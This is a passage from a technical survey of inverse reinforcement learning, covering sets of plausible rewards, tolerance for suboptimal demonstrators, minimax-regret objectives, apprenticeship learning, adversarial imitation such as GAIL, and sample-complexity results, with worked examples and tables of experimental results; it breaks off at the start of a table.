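The ball of linear rewards works with expert-relative regret but not with minimax regret. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the discounted feature totals of a policy and $\mu_E$ those of the expert. The worst expert-relative regret over the ball is the distance $\lVert\mu_E-\mu_\pi\rVert_2$, so the learner tries to match the expert's totals. The worst regret is $\max_{\pi'}\lVert\mu_{\pi'}-\mu_\pi\rVert_2$, which doesn't depend on the expert. Minimising it therefore gives a policy whose totals are near the middle of the achievable totals, whatever the demonstrations contain. Under minimax regret, the expert can influence the policy only through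 the set of plausible rewards.

Assuming that the expert is exactly optimal gives the feasible set described earlier, and a tolerance $e$ widens it. For tasks with a positive return, Huang and colleagues also mention stating the tolerance as a fraction of the best possible return. This fraction needs no units, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect whether it falls within the tolerance. But adding a constant can. In the two-route example, the expert earns 70 out of a possible 90 under $w_2$, a shortfall of 22%. If both routes also collect 30 for arriving, the shortfall falls to 17%, although the expert still earns 20 less than the best possible return.

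A Boltzmann expert takes better actions more often, with $\beta$ setting how noisy the choice is. Lazzati and Metelli show that the rewards that fit such an expert are exactly

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')+\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi_E(a'\mid s)}.$$

As with Cao and colleagues' noisy expert, only one free number per state remains, so the set is a thin surface in the space of rewards. Much of this precision comes from the assumed model of the expert. Under that model, if the expert presses green nine times in ten, red is worse by $2.2\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ doubles the inferred difference. If the expert sometimes presses red out of habit, the thin surface will almost certainly exclude the true reward, whereas a set with a tolerance may still contain it.

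*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) estimates the noise from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Its model gives each demonstrator a bias in the reward and a level of randomness, and fits both along with the shared reward.

Other kinds of evidence can be used in the same way. Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a set of rewards and intersect the sets. For example, if a person prefers one recorded trajectory to another, the corresponding set contains only the rewards under which the preferred trajectory earns at least as much as the other.

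### Why the set needs a bound

The two-route example showed that even a tolerance doesn't limit the scale of a reward under which the expert is optimal. Without such a limit, every policy can have infinite worst-case regret. Lazzati and Metelli give an example of this in an appendix to their paper on reward centroids, which are averages over a bounded part of the feasible set.

A version of it with $\gamma=\tfrac12$ goes as follows. From a starting point, actions 1, 2 and 3 lead to three different rooms, where the agent stays for ever. The expert takes action 1. In the new environment, action 1 leaves the agent at the starting point, where it can choose again, and the other two actions work as before. Two rewards fit the expert for any $k\ge0$:

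- Under $r_1$, the starting point pays nothing and every room pays $k$ per step. All three actions were equally good for the expert.
- Under $r_2$, action 1 at the starting point pays $k$, room 1 pays $k$ per step, and everything else pays nothing. Action 1 was the best choice for the expert.

In the new environment, an agent that always takes action 1 earns nothing under $r_1$, while leaving at once would earn $k$. Its regret is $k$. An agent that takes action 1 with probability $p<1$ at each step does badly under $r_2$, where staying for ever would earn $2k$. Its regret there is

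$$2k-\frac{pk}{1-p/2}=\frac{2k(1-p)}{1-p/2}.$$

So every policy has regret proportional to $k$ under one of the two rewards. The demonstrations don't limit $k$, so every policy has infinite worst-case regret and the objective ranks them all equally.

The usual remedy is to normalise the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli keep every entry between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues keep every feature weight between −1 and 1, and Kim and colleagues require non-negative entries that sum to 1. Each of these constraints makes the worst-case regret finite, but they lead to different policies.

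Suppose an agent has to choose between roads B and C, and ignore discounting. One plausible reward function rewards a single state-action pair on road B, and the other rewards four pairs along road C equally. If each entry can be at most 1, B has a return of 1 under the first function and C has a return of 4 under the second. An agent that takes B with probability $q$ then has regrets of $1-q$ and $4q$, and its worst-case regret is lowest where these are equal, at $q=1/5$. If the entries must sum to 1, each of the four pairs on C is worth only ¼, the regrets are $1-q$ and $q$, and the agent takes B half the time. Bounding the Euclidean length of the reward at 1 gives $q=1/3$. The demonstrations are the same in all three cases, so the bound, even if chosen for convenience, determines how much a concentrated goal counts against a spread-out one.

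Lazzati and Metelli found a related bias in the cube $[-1,1]^{SA}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Their example has two states with two actions each. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2, which it cannot leave. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, staying in state 1 and taking the first action in state 2 is optimal when $r(1,\text{stay})\ge r(2,\text{first})\ge r(2,\text{second})$. These rewards fill a sixth of the cube (a volume of 8/3 out of 16), whereas an even split among the four deterministic policies would give each a quarter. The other policy that stays in state 1 is also optimal on a sixth of the cube, and the two that leave are optimal on a third each, because leaving gives access to the better of the two rewards in state 2.

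Volume matters directly to methods that average over rewards. A worst-case method depends on the extreme rewards instead, so the three roads calculations are a more relevant warning for it. Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias in volume by bounding the value and advantage functions rather than the reward. This splits the volume evenly in the environment of the demonstrations, but the even split can fail in a new environment.

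### Constant rewards and the selection of a single reward

A constant reward, such as the zero reward, is harmless under minimax regret. It is a problem for a method that selects one reward from the set and optimises it, because if the method selects the constant reward, the planner may choose any policy.

Kim and colleagues, who do select a single reward, propose several safeguards. The main one is to pick the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. Another applies when demonstrator $i$ is known to outperform demonstrator $j$ by at least $g$. The reward must then give $i$ a return at least $g$ higher than $j$'s, which rules out constant rewards. These gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. A third requires every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited to be worse than the best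 available action by a margin.

A measured performance gap is evidence about the true reward, but a margin on unvisited state-action pairs assumes that whatever the demonstrators didn't try is bad. This assumption can exclude the true reward if they missed a good option. Constant rewards don't cause problems for minimax regret, so a designer who uses it has no reason to make this assumption just to exclude them.

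### Adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one

Racing teams can observe test drivers and beginners as well as professionals. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies what the weaker drivers' demonstrations add to those of an optimal expert when the designer knows that weaker driver $i$ is at most $e_i$ worse than the expert from every state.

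An optimal expert's behaviour places no upper limit on $\zeta(s,a)$, the penalty for an action the expert avoids. A weaker demonstrator supplies one. If it takes an action that the expert avoids and still does nearly as well, the action can't be very bad. Write $d_i(s\mid s_0)$ for how often, with discounting, demonstrator $i$ visits $s$ after starting in $s_0$. The extra condition is

$$\sum_s d_i(s\mid s_0)\sum_a\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\zeta(s,a)\le e_i\quad\text{for every } s_0,$$

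where $\zeta$ is zero on the expert's own actions. The left side is the demonstrator's total loss, counted mistake by mistake.

In the two rooms with the original wiring, suppose a second person always presses red and loses at most 1 by doing so. If they start in the hall, they press red there with a discounted frequency of 2, so $2\zeta_h\le1$. Starting in the kitchen gives $\zeta_k+\zeta_h\le1$. The reward of 1 per step in the kitchen has $\zeta_h=\zeta_k=\tfrac12$ and satisfies both conditions. The reward of 1 per green press has $\zeta_h=\zeta_k=1$ and violates both, but a reward of ½ per green press satisfies them. The second demonstrator's behaviour therefore limits how much a green press can be worth, but doesn't show whether the expert cares about the button or the kitchen.

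The most useful additional demonstrator acts very differently from the expert and does almost as well. One who behaves just like the expert adds nothing, and neither does one with a very loose bound on how much worse they do. Poiani and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice between two actions that lead to the same place, with rewards between 0 and 1. The expert's choice of the first action rules out half of the unit square of possible reward pairs. A second demonstrator who takes the other action and loses at most 0.5 rules out a quarter of what is left.

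Using the extra information can also require more data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), a preprint of the same work, Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set is never easier in the worst case than estimating the set for the expert alone. It can be much harder when the weaker demonstrators act randomly and take some actions rarely.

### When no demonstrator is optimal

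Often there is no optimal expert to start from. Kim and colleagues therefore use only imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared tolerance $e_k$, and keep the rewards that satisfy every tolerance. They scale occupancies to sum to 1, as well as rewards, so returns and tolerances lie between 0 and 1. With $\mu_0$ as the distribution of starting states and $d_k$ as the occupancy of demonstrator $k$, a reward is in the set if some function $v$ satisfies

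$$v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ge r(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)-\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\le e_k\quad\text{for all } k.$$

The first line makes $v$ an upper bound on the optimal value in every state. The second requires demonstrator $k$ to come within $e_k$ of that bound. Because the optimal value function satisfies the first line, some $v$ meets both conditions exactly when every demonstrator $k$ is within $e_k$ of optimal. All the constraints are jointly linear in $r$ and $v$, so a linear program can search the set.

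Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set. It shrinks the set exactly when, under some reward still in the set, the new demonstrator is suboptimal by more than its declared tolerance. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. If the earlier demonstrators visited $n$ state-action pairs, they are all optimal under the reward that assigns $1/n$ to each of those pairs and zero elsewhere. A new demonstrator that spends a fraction $\alpha$ of its discounted time outside those pairs falls short of optimal by $\alpha/n$, so a tolerance below $\alpha/n$ excludes this reward. With 50 visited pairs and a fifth of the new demonstrator's time spent elsewhere, the tolerance must be below 0.004. This threshold is small because the rewards sum to 1 and are spread over many pairs.

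Kim and colleagues then measure how close the set comes to the one that an optimal demonstrator would have given. Let $\pi^*$ be the unobserved optimal policy and $d^*$ its occupancy. The measure is the largest regret of $\pi^*$ over the rewards in the set. The minimax-regret policy has a worst-case regret no larger than this, so if the true reward is in the set, the measure also bounds that policy's true regret. Both of their results assume that the declared tolerances are large enough not to exclude the target rewards.

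Their first bound applies when the demonstrators are good, at least in combination. For any weighted average of demonstrators, with occupancy $d$ and average tolerance $e$, the measure is at most

$$\lVert d-d^*\rVert_1+e.$$

A mixture can be closer to $d^*$ than any single demonstrator. If its occupancy differs from $d^*$ by 0.1 in total and its average tolerance is 0.05, the bound is 0.15.

The second bound can hold even if every demonstrator is poor, as long as they fail in different ways. For every reward $\tilde r$ under which $\pi^*$ has regret above $\delta$, the theorem requires a comparison reward $r'$, under which $\pi^*$ is optimal, and a demonstrator $k$ whose shortfall under $r'$ is between $e_k-\delta$ and $e_k$. Moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ must also raise the return of $\pi^*$ by more than it raises the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's shortfall under $\tilde r$ is the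 sum of the regret of $\pi^*$ (above $\delta$), the difference between the two increases in return (positive), and the shortfall under $r'$ (at least $e_k-\delta$). This sum exceeds $e_k$, so the demonstrator's constraint excludes $\tilde r$. Every reward under which $\pi^*$ has regret above $\delta$ is therefore excluded, and the measure is at most $\delta$.

The demonstrators can be bad, but the designer must know quite accurately how bad. A cautious overestimate of $e_k$ violates the condition. The condition also refers to the policy nobody has observed, so the designer can't check it from the demonstrations.

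### Comparisons with methods that fit one reward

Kim and colleagues construct two small cases in which methods that fit a single reward go wrong. The first concerns maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes noisily rational demonstrators and picks the reward that makes their actions most probable. There is one state with two actions, and action 1 is best. Suppose one good demonstrator takes action 1 90% of the time and a crowd of bad ones always takes action 2. If the crowd is large enough, the fitted reward favours action 2, even though the method models the crowd as less reliable. The crowd doesn't change the feasible set, because the bad demonstrators' tolerance of 1 excludes no rewards. The good demonstrator's tolerance of 0.1 still means that action 2 can be better by at most $0.1/0.9\approx0.11$. The construction only works if the fitting method gives each bad demonstrator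 nonzero weight.

The second case concerns methods that learn from rankings. Of three possible actions, one demonstrator always takes action 1, the best; two nearly always take action 2; and one always takes action 3. The data rank each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. The standard likelihood for rankings then puts all the reward on action 2, because it features in two of the three wins. The feasible set correctly identifies action 1 as best because the first demonstrator has a declared tolerance of zero. But the ranking data don't include the first demonstrator's wins over the middle two. If the middle two take action 1 rarely enough, adding those two comparisons moves all the reward to action 1. The case therefore shows how a declared tolerance can help when a ranking is incomplete, rather than a fault in rankings themselves.

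The main experiment used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, where the demonstrators differed in which portals they knew how to use. In one series, demonstrator $k$ knew the first $k$ portals, so the last demonstrator was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single portal. Every demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories and had a tolerance of 0.1. The table gives the regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

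| Demonstrators | Kim and colleagues, 1 demonstrator | Kim and colleagues, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more striking because no demonstrator in that series ever became good. However, the measure only checks that the optimal policy does well under the learned reward, so a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. The comparison with a bad baseline policy is meant to rule out such a reward, but the figures don't show how well an agent trained on the learned reward would perform.

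Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test was whether the model scored the correct answer above a copy with one wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. Part of this advantage may come from extra information, because the feasible-set method also received a baseline answer with every tool replaced by "unknown", marked as something to avoid. The maximum-entropy method had only the demonstrators' answers to learn from, and four of the five demonstrators wrote "unknown" on any given call.

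### Choosing the tolerance

In the two-route example, let the set contain $w_1$, under which the expert is optimal, and every average of $w_1$ and $w_2$ under which the expert is at most $e$ below optimal. For $e$ up to 20, the most extreme average puts the expert exactly $e$ below optimal. An agent that takes the expert's route with probability $p$ has regret $10(1-p)$ under $w_1$ and $ep$ under that average. The two regrets are equal at $p=10/(10+e)$, which falls as $e$ grows.

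| $e$ | $p$ | Guaranteed worst regret | Regret if $w_1$ is true | Regret if $w_2$ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If $w_2$ is the true reward, any tolerance below 20 excludes it from the set, and the guarantee does not hold. At $e=5$, the actual regret is four times the guaranteed maximum. If $w_1$ is the true reward, the expert was right, and a larger tolerance makes the agent more cautious, so it more often gives up the better route for one that earns 90 under either reward.

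A value of $e$ means little without the normalisation. When rewards and occupancies each sum to 1, every policy's return lies between the smallest and largest entries of the reward. A tolerance of $e = 0.1$ therefore can't exclude any reward whose largest entry is below 0.1. Kim and colleagues' grid has 2,000 state-action pairs, so this tolerance allows every reward that isn't concentrated on a few of them.

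An empty set of plausible rewards can't be used to detect a tolerance that is too low, because a constant reward satisfies every tolerance, including zero. Performance comparisons are more informative. If one driver is known to outperform another by $g$ on the true objective, the worse driver's tolerance must be at least $g$. Adding such gaps as constraints on the reward can make the set empty, which proves that at least one of the declared tolerances or gaps is wrong.

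Sometimes the designer knows why a demonstrator falls short. If the demonstrator has the right reward but plans with a discount factor of $\gamma'$ instead of $\gamma$, Poiani and colleagues show that for rewards between 0 and 1 the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\gamma-\gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}.$$

For factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 1.8, and the largest possible loss is 10. For 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 10, so it excludes no rewards. They derive a similar bound for a demonstrator who learned under slightly different transition probabilities. They also suggest deriving one from how similar a demonstrator's policy is to the expert's, but a bound that follows from the two policies alone holds under every reward, so it can't rule any out.

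Without such knowledge, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it while watching performance on validation tasks. That requires some way to score performance, which the demonstrations were supposed to replace, though scoring a few tasks may take much less work than specifying a full reward function. A designer can also compute the policy for several tolerances before collecting more evidence. If $p$ barely changes over the credible range, the exact value of $e$ doesn't matter much. In the two-route example, $p$ falls from 2/3 to 1/3 between $e=5$ and $e=20$, so it would be worth finding out how good the expert is.

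## Matching the expert under the least favourable reward

A designer who doesn't know how far the expert falls short of optimal can still compare the agent with the expert. Minimising worst-case expert-relative regret requires only a set of possible rewards and an estimate of the expert's behaviour. This regret is also the easiest kind to compute, because it is linear in the reward. Apprenticeship learning began with this objective in 2004, and adversarial imitation still uses it.

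### From a worst-case reward to a matching problem

Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, so that a policy with feature totals $\mu_\pi$ (many papers call them feature counts or feature expectations) has a return of $w\cdot\mu_\pi$. Its expert-relative regret is $w\cdot g$, where $g=\mu_E-\mu_\pi$ is the gap between the expert's totals and the agent's. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 (an L1 ball), then

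$$w\cdot g\;\le\;\sum_i|w_i|\,|g_i|\;\le\;\max_i|g_i|.$$

The adversary reaches this bound by putting all the weight on the feature with the largest gap and giving the weight the same sign as the gap. Therefore

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert_1\le1} w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu_\pi)=\max_i|\mu_{E,i}-\mu_{\pi,i}|.$$

The right-hand side no longer contains a reward. To minimise the worst case, the agent must match the expert's feature totals as closely as possible. Exceeding the expert's total for a feature is as bad as falling short by the same amount, because the adversary can choose a reward that penalises the feature. The agent doesn't have to copy each action, since different policies can have the same totals.

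Other sets of rewards lead to other distances:

| Rewards available to the adversary | Worst expert-relative regret |
|---|---|
| Linear, absolute weights summing to at most 1 | Largest gap in any feature total |
| Linear, weights of Euclidean length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between the feature totals |
| Any reward between −1 and 1 | Sum of $\lvert d_E(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\rvert$ over all state-action pairs |
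| Any reward that changes by at most the distance between two state-action pairs | Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move one occupancy onto the other |

Researchers call all of these moment matching, because each compares the averages of some test functions under the two policies. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, note that the earlier formulations they build on use symmetric reward sets, which contain $-r$ whenever they contain $r$. The expert's policy is then the solution, with a worst-case regret of zero.

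### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng solved the matching problem with a loop around an ordinary planner. The learner keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
2. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
3. Otherwise, plan for those weights and add the resulting policy to the list.

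Step 1 is a quadratic program, the same one that a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points. When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert whatever the true reward weights are, but which one depends on those weights. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or let the learner mix them. To mix them, the learner finds the weighted average of the listed totals that is nearest to the expert's, then draws one policy at the start of each run, using the weights in that average as probabilities.

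For example, suppose there are two features, and the expert's totals are (4, 2). The learner can follow the expert's policy, policy A with totals (6, 1), policy B with totals (3, 5), or any mixture of them. The list starts with A. The expert's totals minus A's are (−2, 1), so weights in that direction give the widest margin, $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. B is best under those weights, so the planner adds B. The mixture of A and B nearest to the expert uses A 60% of the time and has totals (4.8, 2.6), a distance of 1 from the expert's. The next weights are therefore (−0.8, −0.6). Under them, A and B both earn −5.4 and the expert's policy earns −4.4, so the planner returns the expert's policy. The margin falls to zero, and the learner has copied the expert.

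The last weights give a higher reward for less of both features, but they are not an estimate of what the expert wanted, because the guarantee depends only on matching the totals.

With features between 0 and 1, the loop stops after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

The learner also has to estimate the expert's totals from recordings, and $\frac{2k}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ recordings are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. If the true reward isn't exactly linear in the features, the possible shortfall grows by an amount on the order of the linear approximation's largest error.

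### Knowing which features are good

A learner that matches a bad expert will perform badly. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, kept the expert as the benchmark but changed the set of rewards. Their designer defines each feature so that more of it is better, for example by counting the time spent without a collision. The weights are then non-negative and sum to 1. The worst case for the agent is now its smallest lead over the expert on any feature,

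$$\min_w w\cdot(\mu_\pi-\mu_E)=\min_i(\mu_{\pi,i}-\mu_{E,i}),$$

so the agent no longer loses anything by having more of a feature than the expert.

In the example, A's leads over the expert are (2, −1) and B's are (−1, 3). An agent that plays A with probability $p$ and B otherwise has leads of $3p-1$ and $3-4p$. As $p$ rises, the first lead grows and the second shrinks, so the smaller lead is largest when the two are equal, at $p=4/7$. Both leads are then $5/7$, so the agent beats the expert by exactly $5/7$ under every allowed reward. No policy can guarantee more, because under the weights (4/7, 3/7) the expert earns 22/7, A and B both earn 27/7, and no mixture earns more.

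If the weights can have either sign, the adversary can choose (−1, 0), and the same mixture then does worse than the expert by $5/7$. The game and the policies haven't changed, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing the signs.

More generally, von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places. For a bounded, closed and convex set of rewards $\mathcal R$, this gives

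$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_E,r)\big]=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J^*(r)-J(\pi_E,r)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expert's smallest shortfall under any reward in the set. The agent can therefore guarantee an improvement only if the expert is suboptimal under every reward that the designer considers possible. The expert is always optimal under the zero reward, so including that reward in the set reduces the guaranteed improvement to zero. This is why Syed and Schapire's weights have to sum to exactly 1. If they could sum to less, the set would include the zero reward, and copying the expert would tie with the 4/7 mixture.

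So the designer has to be right that the expert's policy is suboptimal. Apart from the zero reward, the expert's policy in the example is optimal only under rewards that penalise both features. If the expert is highly skilled, the designer has the signs of the feature weights wrong, and the policy meant to improve on the expert's is worse than a copy of it.

When the designer doesn't know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negation. Doing this for every feature makes their algorithm copy the expert. If the designer knows only that the first feature is good, the adversary can put all its weight on the second feature, with whichever sign hurts the agent, so the guaranteed improvement is again zero. But playing A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4 gives totals of (5.25, 2), which match the expert on the second feature and beat it on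 the first. This mixture is never worse than the expert and usually better, but it has the same worst case as a copy, so a designer who wants it has to add a tie-breaking rule.

The other worst-case objectives give different mixtures for the same non-negative weights. Under minimax regret, the worst cases are again at the extreme weights, where the best totals are 6 and 5. The regrets there are $3(1-p)$ and $4p$, which are equal when the agent plays A with probability $p = 3/7$. Under maximin return, the agent equalises the totals $3+3p$ and $5-4p$, so $p = 2/7$.

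### Solving the game with multiplicative weights

A large environment has too many deterministic policies to list, so Syed and Schapire used a multiplicative-weights algorithm that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games. The algorithm starts with equal weights on the features. In each round, a planner finds the best policy for the current weights, and the learner computes how much that policy exceeds the expert on each feature. The learner then lowers the weights of features on which the policy exceeds the expert, relative to those on which it falls short. After $T$ rounds, the learner mixes all the policies equally.

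In the example, suppose each weight is multiplied by $e^{-0.1\times\text{lead}}$ and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. The first seven rounds are:

| Round | Weight on feature 1 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | B |
| 2 | 0.599 | A |
| 3 | 0.525 | B |
| 4 | 0.622 | A |
| 5 | 0.550 | B |
| 6 | 0.646 | A |
| 7 | 0.574 | A |

After the seventh round the weight is back at 0.500 and the cycle repeats. A appears in four of the seven rounds, so the equal mixture is exactly the 4/7 solution. With most step sizes the mixture would only come close to it.

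The algorithm works because of two facts. The planner finds the best policy for the current weights, so its lead under those weights is always at least the value of the game, $v^*$ (here $5/7$). And the weight updates have a no-regret property, which means that over many rounds the adversary does almost as well on average as if it had used the best fixed weights from the start. The mixture's lead under those fixed weights therefore can't be much below $v^*$. If planning is exact and the other errors are negligible, the lead is at least $v^*-\epsilon$ with high probability after

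$$T\ge\frac{81\ln k}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

rounds. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's bound, but the constants are large. With ten features, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound is about 37,000 rounds of planning, for returns that lie between −10 and 10.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The features rewarded driving fast, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The table compares their method with a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

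| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

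The last row comes from setting the expert's totals to zero, which turns the objective into maximin return. This agent avoided every collision, as did the agent that learned from the bad expert, but the agent that learned from the fast expert collided about once every two seconds. One of the allowed rewards counts only speed, and under that reward a slower agent scores lower than the fast expert. The fast expert's demonstrations therefore made the agent drive faster and collide more often than it would have without them.

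### A linear program that gives a single policy

Both algorithms usually return a mixture that draws one policy at the start and follows it throughout. In the example, an agent that draws B has a lead of −1 on the first feature for the whole run, even though the average over runs is positive. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee on its own, but which one depends on the unknown reward.

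Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated planning with a single optimisation. With non-negative weights, the problem is to choose an occupancy measure $d$ and a number $v$ that

$$\text{maximise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a)-\mu_{E,i}\ge v\ \text{ for every feature } i,$$

along with the balance equations that make $d$ the occupancy of some policy. These constraints are all linear. The optimal $d$ then gives the policy

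$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')},$$

which may choose randomly at each step but follows the same rule throughout. Converting a mixture's occupancy in the same way gives a single policy with the same return under every reward.

Using a standard solver, Syed, Bowling and Schapire found solutions up to 100 times faster than with earlier methods. But the program needs a variable for every state-action pair and a model of the transitions, so it can't be used directly for a robot with continuous joint angles.

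### Adversarial imitation with neural networks

Hand-chosen features also limit which differences between policies the adversary can detect. Two policies with the same feature totals score the same under any weights, even when the true reward depends on something else. Allowing any reward between −1 and 1 solves this, but then a small set of recordings isn't enough. In a large environment, the adversary could reward only the recorded state-action pairs and penalise everything else, including equally good behaviour that the expert happened not to show.

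In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which represents both the policy and the adversary with neural networks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, describe it as occupancy matching with a penalty on the reward and a bonus for keeping the policy random. The adversary is a discriminator, a classifier $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the agent instead of the expert. The objective is

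$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb E_\pi[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H$ measures the policy's randomness and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator a little further to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Give each of the agent's pairs a reward of $-\log D(s,a)$, which is higher if the pair looks more like the expert's.
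4. Improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning on these rewards and the randomness bonus.

In a single choice between two buttons, suppose the expert always presses green and the agent presses green half the time. With equal amounts of data from each, a third of the green presses and all of the red presses come from the agent. A perfect discriminator therefore outputs 1/3 for green and 1 for red, which gives rewards of $\log3\approx1.10$ and 0, so the agent learns to press green more often. Once the agent always presses green, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for green, and the reward for green is $\log2\approx0.69$.

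When the policy matches the expert perfectly in a longer task, the reward becomes the same constant on every state-action pair the expert visits. The final discriminator therefore doesn't show which of the expert's actions mattered, and planning with it in a new environment would be unreliable. With a perfect discriminator and no randomness bonus, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy and the expert's, another distance that is zero when the two match.

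Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and two newer adversarial methods, OPT-AIL and their own MB-AIL, on three simulated walking robots. They used 64 expert recordings for each robot and averaged the results over three runs. OPT-AIL learns value estimates, and MB-AIL also learns a model of the environment.

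| Robot | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

The adversarial methods did much better than cloning, most of all on the humanoid. None of them beat the expert, as one would expect from methods that match the expert's behaviour.

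To outperform the expert, Zhao and colleagues train a model on the demonstrations to predict what happens next, then add a second term to the objective that rewards the agent for reaching situations where the model predicts badly. They report scores above the expert's on Atari games and simulated robots. As with Syed and Schapire's signs, the improvement depends on an assumption that doesn't come from the demonstrations, in this case that unfamiliar situations are worth seeking out. They acknowledge that such rewards can lead to an objective the demonstrations don't imply. PAGAR, a later neural method, instead changes the benchmark, comparing the agent with a second trained policy.

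### The game-theoretic account

In 2021, Gokul Swamy and coauthors described all these algorithms as ways of finding an equilibrium between a policy and a reward. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses their distinction between dual and primal algorithms. In a dual algorithm, the reward changes slowly through no-regret updates, and reinforcement learning finds a good policy for each new reward. Syed and Schapire's algorithm is dual. A primal algorithm changes the policy slowly and chooses the worst reward for it each time. GAIL doesn't fit neatly into either category because it updates both the policy and the reward in small steps.

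Matching rewards along the agent's own trajectories also helps in long tasks. If the average reward at each step is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, the total shortfall over $H$ steps is at most $\epsilon H$. Cloning controls errors only in the states that the expert visited, so its shortfall can grow with $H^2$ as mistakes take the agent into unfamiliar states.

### How much data the game needs

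Recent theoretical work studies how many demonstrations and how much practice in the environment a learner needs to reach an error of $\epsilon$. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, study tasks in which both the transitions and the true reward are linear in $d$ known features. They remove the assumption, made in earlier work on this setting, that every policy the learner tries explores all the feature directions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already knows the environment and that the reward is linear in the features. The table compares these results with those of Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants.

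| Result | Main assumptions | What $\epsilon$ measures | Demonstrations | Practice runs |
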